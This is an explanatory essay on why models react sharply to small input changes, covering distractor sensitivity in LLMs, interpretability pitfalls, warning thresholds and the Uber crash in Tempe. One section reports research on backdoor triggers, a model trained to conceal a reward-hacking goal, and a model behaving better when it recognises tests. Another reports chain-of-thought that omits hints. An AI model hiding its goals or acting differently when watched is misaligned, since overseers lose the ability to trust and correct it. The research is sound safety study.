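The open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 36 J all four times. But the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer was 1.03 lower with the largest floor than with the smallest, so the probability fell by a factor of about 2.8. Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if this logarithm falls by at least 0.5 between the first version and any of the other three, which means the probability falls by a factor of at least about 1.65. A family can therefore be sensitive even if the answer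 never changes. The researchers supplied the right answer and read off its probability, so random sampling did not affect the measurement.

| Detail that varies | Example | Families tested | Sensitive in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated quantity | area of the floor | 35 | 34.3% |
| A quantity with the same units as the answer | torque of a separate machine | 100 | 53.0% |
| The units of the given quantity | 200 W written as 0.2 kW | 5 | 100% |
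| All | | 140 | 50.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive on 22.9% of the same 140 families, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, was sensitive on 27.1%. Because only 25 families were sensitive for both Qwen and Llama, the researchers conclude that sensitivity depends on the pairing of model and problem. But those 25 make up most of Llama's 32 sensitive families, and chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 16, so some problems seem to trigger sensitivity in both models.

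Among the same-unit distractors, the probability of the right answer fell most when the irrelevant number nearly matched that answer. In one family, the right answer is a torque of 6.928 N·m, and a separate machine nearby produces 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 N·m. Changing the irrelevant torque from 3.5 to 6.9 cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

This drop is less dramatic than it sounds, because Qwen had already given the exact right answer almost no probability. It got all four versions wrong. When the irrelevant torque was 6.9, it wrote 6.84, much closer to the right answer than the 13.86 it wrote when the torque was 3.5. Across all 100 families with same-unit distractors, the correlation between the size of the drop and how close the distractor was to the answer was only 0.07.

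Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe to predict from Qwen's hidden states whether a family was sensitive. Its input was the hidden state at layer 18 of 28, taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and averaged over the four versions. They tested the probe on each of 135 families after training it on the other 134.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.760, where guessing would give 0.5. A baseline that needs much less computation, and uses only how uncertain the model was about its next word, reached 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so the experiment does not show which method is better. When the researchers set the thresholds so that each method flagged 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the baseline missed 64%.

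Some of the probe's success comes from features that have little to do with sensitivity. A classifier given only the words of the prompt scored 0.651. Another probe, trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, scored 0.766 at predicting sensitivity, probably because hard problems are often sensitive too. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the first probe's success, since that probe still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that the second probe could explain.

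There is little evidence that the probe would work on new kinds of problem. When the researchers left out one area of physics at a time, it scored 0.750. Probes trained on shuffled labels would normally score about 0.5, but they averaged 0.734 in the same test, so the test itself seems to inflate the scores. The probe's errors suggest that it partly recognises types of problem. It gave one family about Ohm's law a 97% chance of being sensitive, although Qwen's confidence in the right answer had not fallen.

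A probe can show that hidden states contain information about a reaction, but not that this information causes it. To look for a cause, Mishra and colleagues disabled selected attention heads in Qwen and tested it on 20 strongly sensitive families with same-unit distractors. They measured normalised recovery, the share of the original drop in confidence that disappears when the heads are disabled.

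Disabling four heads at layer 16 gave an average recovery of 1.87. A recovery of 1 means the distractor no longer lowers the model's confidence. At 1.87, the distractor raises confidence instead, so a drop of 2.0 in the logarithm becomes a rise of 1.74. One of the four heads accounted for almost all of the recovery.

The researchers compared this with several other interventions:

| Intervention in Qwen | Average recovery |
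|---|---|
| Disable four heads at layer 16 | 1.87 |
| Disable only the most important of the four | 1.85 |
| Insert activity from a stable family that also has a distractor | 0.59 |
| Disable heads at another layer | 0.37 |
| Make random changes of the same size | 0.02 |

The random changes did almost nothing, and disabling the four heads left accuracy on 40 other families almost unchanged, at 71.3% compared with 70.0%. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from general damage to the model. But if the heads only passed on the distractor's influence, disabling them should have made the model equally confident in every version. The reversal suggests they also do something else.

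The result does not extend far beyond these families. Disabling the same heads worked on five families with unrelated quantities, but had a strong effect on only one of five in which the units changed. In Llama, the same procedure gave an average recovery of 1.75, with a 95% interval from −3.46 to 6.65, which is compatible with no effect. In DeepSeek, the recovery was 0.09. The measure becomes unstable when the original drop is small, because it divides by that drop. A fair test in the other models would need families on which those models show large drops.

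The details in DECOY were proved algebraically to have no effect on the answer before anyone looked inside Qwen. Without that proof, an auditor would have learned only that certain attention heads respond to a number in the text, and the same heads may well respond to numbers that matter in other problems.

### One switch for right and wrong reactions

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one mechanism produces both correct reactions and mistakes. Anthropic reports that the model answers "basketball" when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. This sharp reaction to a changed surname is correct, because the model could only guess Batkin's sport.

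The researchers traced the reaction with a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret and trained to imitate the originals. It then graphs how these components influence one another on a particular prompt. The components respond to "features", which here are internal patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a familiar name.

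The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. One group of features leads it to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the first group, and the model answers. To test this, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Michael Batkin, and the model claimed that he plays chess.

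The switch can also fail without any interference, when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Here too, changing the name sharply changed the response, but this time the answer about Karpathy was an error.

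The switch responds to whether the name is familiar, but the right response depends on whether the model has learned the particular fact. A model trained on a lot of text about someone has usually learned what sport they play or what they have written, so familiarity is a useful guide, though it sometimes fails.

An auditor who found this switch would understand why the model answered, but would still have to check the answer. The model's internal features may help the auditor decide which answers to check. In the Karpathy case, several features that respond to known names were active, but more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Weak activity might be a warning, but we can't tell how reliable it would be from one comparison.

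In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism using a different tool, sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these patterns indicate whether a model recognises, for example, an athlete. An earlier version of the paper reports that manipulating the patterns could make a model refuse questions about people it recognised or invent facts about people it did not. This makes it less likely that the switch is a product of Anthropic's method or peculiar to one model.

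### Changes beneath an unchanged answer

A small edit may change how a model weighs the words of a question even if the answer stays the same. Qin and colleagues looked for such changes in 50 open models by measuring interactions between words.

An interaction is what a group of words contributes jointly, beyond what its smaller groups contribute. To calculate it, the researchers mask some of the words and record the model's score v for each combination of visible words. For two words a and b, the interaction is

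$$I = v(a \text{ and } b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}).$$

One of their examples is "green hand", an expression for a beginner. Suppose a model's score for the meaning "beginner" is 0 when both words are masked, 0.1 when only "green" is visible, 0.2 when only "hand" is visible, and 1.5 when both are. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2, so most of the score comes from the combination. The same principle applies to larger groups of words, and together the interactions add up to the full score.

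In another example, the question is which of four animals does not lay eggs, and the right answer is B, dogs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the text around the question made a model choose A, chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model had apparently stopped combining the negation with the animal it applied to. Knowing this is more informative than knowing only that the capital letters flipped the answer.

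Qin and colleagues presented each multiple-choice question in five layouts with the same meaning. When two layouts led to different answers, about half of the important interactions changed from supporting the right answer to opposing it, or the reverse. Only 2.7–6.8% kept their direction and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most important interactions were unstable by these standards. An unchanged answer may therefore hide large shifts that cancel out or are too small in total to flip it.

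Interactions among many words were the least stable, perhaps partly because they accumulate small shifts from more scores. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one between eight words combines 256. If all the scores shifted independently by similar amounts, the eight-word interaction would typically shift eight times as much as the two-word one.

Qin and colleagues calculate the interactions from the model's outputs on masked texts, not from its hidden states, although they present the interactions as the model's internal logic. The interactions show which combinations of words the output depends on, but the network may compute that output in some other way.

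### Reactions that reveal a model's training

Some sharp reactions are consistent because the model learned them in training. A planted trigger, such as the phrase in the poisoning experiments described earlier, produces the same response whenever it appears, so repeated runs agree. Copies of the model retrained on the same poisoned data react to it too. The retrained-copies test would therefore show that the reaction comes from a pattern in the data, but not that someone planted it. The reaction is still over-sensitivity, because the phrase does not change the right answer.

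An auditor who knows the trigger can treat texts with and without it as a minimal pair and patch between them. Usually the auditor does not know the trigger and has to look for signs of the unwanted behaviour instead. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple probes, trained without examples of the trigger, could predict almost perfectly when models with a planted trigger were about to misbehave. However, they tested the probes on models deliberately built to misbehave, and other triggers may be harder to detect.

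The layout of a text can also set off a trained behaviour. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found internal features that represented the biases. One of these features was active in all 100 short texts when the researchers laid them out as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of them without that layout.

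The model had also learned to follow a poem with a verse about the poem itself, because its training texts described reward models as favouring such verses. In one example, suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%, which is good evidence that the features helped cause the habit. But the researchers already knew which biases the training texts described, so the features were easier to recognise than those of an unknown goal would be.

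A model may also react to a cue that suggests someone is testing it, even if nobody planted that reaction. Suppose a model refuses to delete a customer's medical records without permission when the company in the request is called "Example Corp", but deletes them when the company has a realistic name. Refusing is right in both cases, so the name should make no difference. A tester who used only "Example Corp" would see the model refuse every time and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

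Varying the company's name would expose the problem only if the tester thought to do it. Researchers can instead look for internal patterns that distinguish obvious tests from ordinary requests, suppress those patterns and repeat the test. Anthropic tried this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The model had therefore probably behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, although suppressing part of a network can also disturb it in other ways.

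## When do explanations of a sharp reaction mislead?

An explanation drawn from a model's internals can be wrong even when the model's answer is right. Some methods give different results after a harmless edit. Others miss a pattern the model relies on, or create an effect that never occurs in its ordinary runs. The reasons a language model writes for its answer can also omit whatever changed that answer.

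### Explanations that change too easily

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier. The simplest kind gives pixel j the importance

$$I_j = \frac{|\partial S/\partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial S/\partial x_i|},$$

where S is the score of the predicted class. Each pixel's importance is therefore its slope as a share of all the slopes.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to 512 correctly classified photographs that would alter the map of important pixels but not the label. Changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel were enough. In a photograph of a truck, the highlighted region moved to a cloud above it. Even random changes of this size pushed, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels out of the top 1,000.

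The researchers argue that the maps are correct and the network is fragile. To see how both can be true, suppose a score equals the larger of two pixel values. At (0.50, 0.49), only the first pixel affects the score, and at (0.50, 0.51), only the second does. Between these inputs, the map moves entirely from the first pixel to the second while the score rises by 0.01, and both maps are accurate.

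This defence doesn't cover every method. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to the input data that had no effect on the model, and many methods still gave misleading results. Some methods, for example, multiply a pixel's slope by its value. If a model computes 2x and x is 0.1, such a method reports a contribution of 0.2. If every pixel value is instead stored with 1 added, and the model first subtracts that 1, its answers don't change. The method, however, multiplies 2 by 1.1 and reports 2.2, so the fault lies in the explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, also note that explanations can change faster than the model they describe.

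Someone who compares the maps from before and after a sharp reaction will therefore usually find a difference, whether or not it is related to the reaction. It makes sense to measure a noise floor for the explanation too, by making a few edits that don't change the output and checking how much the map changes.

Sparse autoencoders, which Ferrando and colleagues used to find patterns for familiar names, have a similar problem. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) compared the most active features before and after changing one token (a word or part of a word) in short texts. When an algorithm chose the token to disrupt the features as much as possible, the two sets overlapped by only about 20–30%. Attacks meant to switch off a particular feature succeeded about 90% of the time.

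To test whether the model's hidden states had changed as much as the list of features, the researchers trained probes on those states to recognise one broad property of a text, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more often in the altered texts, so the hidden states mostly kept it even though the list of features changed. But a probe for one property can't show that everything else stayed the same. The researchers also assume that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly, which is false for a word like "not".

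In a gentler test, the researchers replaced one word with a synonym. The overlap in active features was 66–73%, depending on the model and autoencoder, but no synonym switched off any of the strongly active features they had selected. An auditor can probably trust a strongly active feature more than the full list of active ones, at least when nobody is trying to attack the tool. Li and colleagues suggest using their attacks to filter out unreliable features rather than rejecting sparse autoencoders.

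### Artefacts nobody was looking for

An explanation can also look normal when the model relies on an artefact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models they had deliberately made faulty. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and in the training images of one class they added a hospital tag, added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the artefact to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

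The table shows results for four kinds of saliency map on hand X-rays with the tag. A similarity of 1 means two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Sound model on a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 |
| Faulty model and sound model on the same untagged X-ray | 0.35–0.75 |

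The first row shows that the maps can reveal the tag if someone thinks to examine a tagged X-ray. But the second row shows that they also partly highlight the tag when the model doesn't use it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a fault.

The third row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and examines ordinary X-rays. Three of the four methods scored below 0.40, so their maps differed between the faulty and the sound model. The difference wouldn't help much, because an ordinary X-ray contains no tag to highlight and most users have no sound copy of the model to compare. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

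The researchers also tried a method in which the user names a concept and measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the method did not distinguish faulty models from sound ones. In a study with 200 people, the only group that rejected a faulty model was the one that used this method and knew about possible artefacts in advance.

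*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more hopeful claim that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown artefacts. It also compares explanations from models with and without the fault. Even if these explanations differ measurably, an auditor with only one model would have to recognise the sign of a fault without a sound model to compare it with.

### Patches that open an idle pathway

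Activation patching is more direct, because it changes something inside the model and measures the effect. But a hidden state carries many kinds of information, so researchers often try to patch only one direction within it. Distributed alignment search learns this direction by looking for a patch that makes the model give the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce that answer by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

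Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns the input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes

$$\text{output} = 0 \times \text{first} + 2 \times \text{second} + 1 \times \text{third}.$$

The first number varies with the input but has no effect. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

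| Copied from the run with input 5 | Hidden numbers after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first and second numbers | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the sum of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the sum has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch splits the increase equally between the two numbers. This makes the second number 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run, and that value changes the output. The patch fully restores the answer by the usual measure, although neither of the first two numbers contributes to the answer in ordinary runs. Copying both numbers completely has no effect, which shows the problem.

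Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a text like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers patched between texts that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. They patched both at one layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and in the running total to which every layer adds its result.

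| What they patched | Unimportant layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that (almost) nothing later reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

At the unimportant layer, patching the learned direction had a large effect, but most of that effect vanished without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the running total, all three patches had similar effects, which suggests that the model uses that direction.

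In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and object to the test in the second row. They apply it to the copying network's third number, which does carry the signal. They calculate that the patch without its disconnected part raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a sound explanation.

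Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the 1.8 comes from leaving it short. If we restore its length to 1 before patching, the output is 5 and the third number passes. But the misleading direction from the last row of the first table then passes too, and without the rescaling both fail. The copying network therefore supports neither version of the test. In GPT-2, where a layer's output has 768 numbers instead of one, the test can at least give different results for different directions.

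Wu and colleagues also report that patching the learned direction at the unimportant layer made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a null result. But as the previous section explained, a part of the model can matter without flipping the answer, so Makelov and colleagues relied mainly on scores.

The rest of the dispute is partly about wording. Wu and colleagues see such directions as real facts about how the network represents information, and Makelov and colleagues accept that they can be described as two effects that normally cancel out. The cancellation is what matters when investigating a sharp reaction, because if two effects cancelled in the run that produced the reaction, neither explains it, even though patching one alone would change the output.

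Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this into a general check. They prove that if a hidden state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposite effect. In the copying network, patching the sum of the first two numbers raises the output by 4, patching their difference lowers it by 4, and patching both numbers changes nothing.

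In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, researchers patched internal states between film reviews that led it to continue with "terrible" and reviews that led it to continue with "great". Just before the output, patching one learned direction changed the balance between the two words three times as much as patching the whole state. The usual objective for training such a direction rewards ever larger effects. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when the researchers instead trained the search to match the effect of switching the whole input. An auditor should therefore also patch the whole state at the same place, and should not treat a larger effect from a learned direction as stronger evidence.

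### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, but those steps can leave out something that changed the answer. Researchers can test for this with a minimal pair, the same question with and without a hint about the answer. In the cases where the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

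If a model's reasoning mentions only 25% of the hints that change its answer, a missing mention is weak evidence that a hint had no effect. Suppose a hint changes the answer in half of all cases, and the reasoning never mentions a hint the model did not use. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint changed the answer falls only from 50% to 43%. A mention would be much stronger evidence that the hint did change the answer.

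How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A developer who tested only harmful hints would greatly overestimate how complete the model's stated reasoning is.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. In an invented example, a model says "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. It supports the first answer with the rivers' lengths and the second with the countries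 they cross. Either explanation might convince someone who saw only one question.

The best argument for still reading the reasoning is that models trained to reason at length do better in these tests than other models, though not perfectly. *Lie to Me* cites one comparison that found them substantially more faithful, but that comparison covered only hints in which the user suggests an answer. One can also test the reasoning directly by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the steps it wrote.

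### The same explanation for a right and a wrong answer

Better tools could fix many of these problems, but even a perfect account of the model would not show whether its answer is right. Suppose two teams each train a network to detect pneumonia, and both networks learn to raise the predicted risk when a faint streak crosses the lower lung. The disease causes the streak in the first team's X-rays, while in the second team's it comes from a scanner at a hospital with many pneumonia patients.

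The two networks could have identical weights. Any method that uses only the weights and an X-ray would then give the same result for both, whether that result is a saliency map, a set of active features or the recovery after patching, even though the first network has learned a sign of disease and the second an artefact. A method that looks up influential training images would return different images for the two networks, but both sets might show streaked lungs labelled "pneumonia".

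Real models have learned such artefacts. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. They add that deciding whether a pattern is an artefact ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

In the case of the streak, an accurate explanation would at least show the doctors what to investigate, for example by X-raying the same patient on a different scanner.

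## What should a system do while the question is open?

An operator or an automatic control often has to respond to a sharp reaction before anyone knows whether it is real. The right response depends on how likely the reaction is to be real and on how much harm would result from acting on a fault or ignoring a real event, so a reaction that is probably a fault can still be worth acting on.

### When to act on a probable fault

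The cost-loss rule combines the probability with the costs. Let p be the probability that the event is real, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would prevent. Acting costs C whether or not the event is real. Doing nothing costs L if the event is real, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

In the earlier base-rate example, about 8% of the system's reactions were responses to real events. If acting causes a loss of 1 but prevents a loss of 20 when the event is real, the system should act whenever the probability of a real event is above 1/20, or 5%. It should therefore act here, even though a fault is more than eleven times as likely as a real event. Over 100 such reactions, acting every time would lose 100, while ignoring them all would lose 8 × 20 = 160. This conclusion depends on the 8% being roughly correct. If only 3% of the reactions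 were responses to real events, ignoring them all would lose 60, which is less than the 100 lost by acting every time.

There are usually more than two options. Suppose the operator of the pressure tank can also lower the pressure a little, which costs 0.2 and prevents 60% of the expected loss. The table gives the average cost of each option, including any loss it fails to prevent.

| Probability that the danger is real | Do nothing | Lower the pressure | Shut down |
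|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.20** | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 8% | 1.60 | **0.84** | 1.00 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 1.80 | **1.00** |

At a probability of 8%, shutting down is better than doing nothing, but lowering the pressure is better still. A mildly disruptive precaution makes sense at a much lower probability than a highly disruptive one.

The operator could also check before shutting down. The reviewer in the base-rate example, who confirms 90% of real reactions and 10% of faults, would confirm about 16% of all reactions. Shutting down only after a confirmation costs about 0.16 on average, and the real events that the reviewer misses add another 0.16. The total of 0.32 is much less than the cost of shutting down every time, provided that no harm occurs before the check is finished. If nearly half of the real events would cause harm during the check, shutting down at once would cost less.

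### Fifteen days of false warnings

Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, erupted suddenly in December 2019 while tourists were visiting, killing 22 people and severely injuring 25. Researchers have since built a learned system that uses subtle changes in ground vibrations to estimate the probability of an eruption within the next 48 hours.

In 2026, researchers re-examined the performance of a volcano warning system at five volcanoes in New Zealand, Japan, Chile and Russia. Their article in Hindustan Times, *Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms*, reports that the system anticipated four of five eruptions at Whakaari in data not used in training. The tradeoff would have been about 15 days a year under a warning without an eruption.

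Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the volcano erupts. If it erupts once every two years on average, the system anticipates 0.8 eruptions and produces about 30 days of false warnings over two years. Closing the island during warnings is then worthwhile if the loss prevented at each anticipated eruption exceeds the cost of about 38 days of closure. That loss must be averaged over all eruptions, including those at night, when hardly anyone is there. The researchers note that several earlier eruptions in New Zealand were near-misses for this reason.

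Five eruptions are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a system anticipates four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

*Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting* (Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin, 2026) estimates that such forecasts could reduce avoidable losses by 30–90%. The researchers looked back at the Whakaari eruption and the 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan, which killed 63 people, and added hypothetical disasters. They conclude that a forecast is most valuable when it minimises missed eruptions, rather than when it is most statistically accurate. Missed eruptions can't be the only criterion, because a permanent warning would miss none, and their analysis also counts the cost of false alarms. They report that the best warning thresholds fall within a stable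 range across volcanoes and cost assumptions. They say their model is not a full cost-benefit analysis of volcano monitoring.

An alert threshold implies a judgement about costs. According to the Rotorua Daily Post, an earlier version of the system raised an alert when the probability of an eruption reached 8.5%, and each alert lasted about five days. By the cost-loss rule, that threshold is right if an evacuation prevents a loss about 12 times its cost. Closing a ski field costs more in high season, so the same probability may justify closing it in one month but not in another. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) applies similar reasoning to people's lives by calculating the probability of death at which an evacuation breaks even.

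False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. In 1976, authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated people from around a volcano, but no magma reached the surface. Discover's *Forecasting Doom* puts the cost at $342 million, about 60% of the island's annual economic output, and quotes a geophysicist who says that scientists' credibility suffered too. If a false alarm leads a fifth of the population to ignore the next warning, that warning prevents less harm, and the difference should be counted against the false alarm. The Whakaari researchers reply that tsunami sirens sound far more often than damaging waves arrive, yet communities still evacuate. They credit good communication and public trust, so the damage from a false alarm probably depends on how the authorities explain it.

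### Waiting, voting and slowing down

An automatic control may have only a fraction of a second to respond, which is too short for a review. Engineers therefore build general precautions against false reactions into the system. Each precaution delays the response or makes the system miss some real events.

The simplest approach is to wait until a reaction persists before acting on it. Suppose a sensor reacts in 90% of readings when there is a real change and in 1% when there isn't, with each reading independent of the last.

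| The system responds to | Real changes caught | False alarms | Earliest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single reaction | 90% | 1% | first reading |
| any two reactions in three readings | 97% | 0.03% | second reading |
| three reactions in a row | 73% | 0.0001% | third reading |

Requiring two out of three readings to show the change reduces both false alarms and missed changes, but takes longer. Requiring three in a row nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of real changes, because a single failed reading resets the count. Both rules miss an event that is over before the second reading. They also offer little protection if the readings aren't independent, since a sensor that sticks at a wrong value will pass any test of persistence.

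Voting compares readings from several sensors at the same moment. If three gauges show 1.00, 1.01 and 5.00, their average is 2.34, but the middle value is 1.01. If the system uses the middle value, no single gauge can cause a false alarm, however wrong it is. Two gauges with the same fault still can. Voting can also suppress a real local danger. If only one gauge is close enough to a blocked pipe to register the rising pressure, the other two will outvote it.

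Separate thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm stop it from switching on and off repeatedly. If an alarm sounds at 1.00 and the readings are 0.99, 1.01, 0.98, 1.02, 0.97, 1.01 and 0.94, a single threshold makes it sound three times. If it clears only below 0.95, it sounds once and stops at the last reading. But if the readings settle at 0.97, the alarm can continue long after the danger has passed.

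A rate limit restricts how fast the response can change. If a valve can close by at most 10% per second, a false reading that lasts a fifth of a second closes it by only 2%. But in a real emergency, the valve takes ten seconds to close completely.

Finally, the system can hand the decision to a person, who may recognise a situation that the designers did not anticipate. But the person needs time to notice the problem and understand it. A car at 45 miles per hour covers 20 metres every second, so a driver who takes two seconds to look up and brake travels 40 metres in that time. Alarm fatigue can add to the delay.

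When a system applies several of these measures one after another, the delays add up.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its classification of her kept changing. The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

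| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
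| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Herzberg was a person pushing a bicycle throughout, so these label changes were over-sensitivity. They did so much harm because of how another part of the software predicted where objects would go. It combined an object's previous positions with a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle, but stopped using the previous positions whenever the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It also assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

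Although the system's label for Herzberg kept changing, she moved steadily, and her successive positions would have shown that she was approaching the car's lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision. It could have stopped in roughly 42 metres under its own braking limits, so it had enough time to stop if it had predicted her path correctly.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a second rule then suppressed braking for one second, most of the time left, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this rule because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the crash, although investigators did not say that unnecessary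 braking caused those collisions.

Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. The system limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full braking from zero took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time remaining. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within these limits as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to 30–35. Full permitted braking from the first instant would have reduced it to about 17. A third rule prevented even the smaller reduction. If the permitted braking could not avoid a collision, the system would slow the car gradually and sound an alert instead of using that braking to make the collision less severe.

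That rule is hard to justify by weighing the possible harms. Once a collision is almost certain, there is little risk of braking unnecessarily, and a slower impact is usually less deadly.

The operator was the last safeguard, and the NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that often comes with supervising a system that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The software gave her no signal when the one-second pause began and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

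Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the real system might have performed worse.

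After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a collision. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers knew the details of this crash when they made the changes, so that result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

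### Qantas Flight 72

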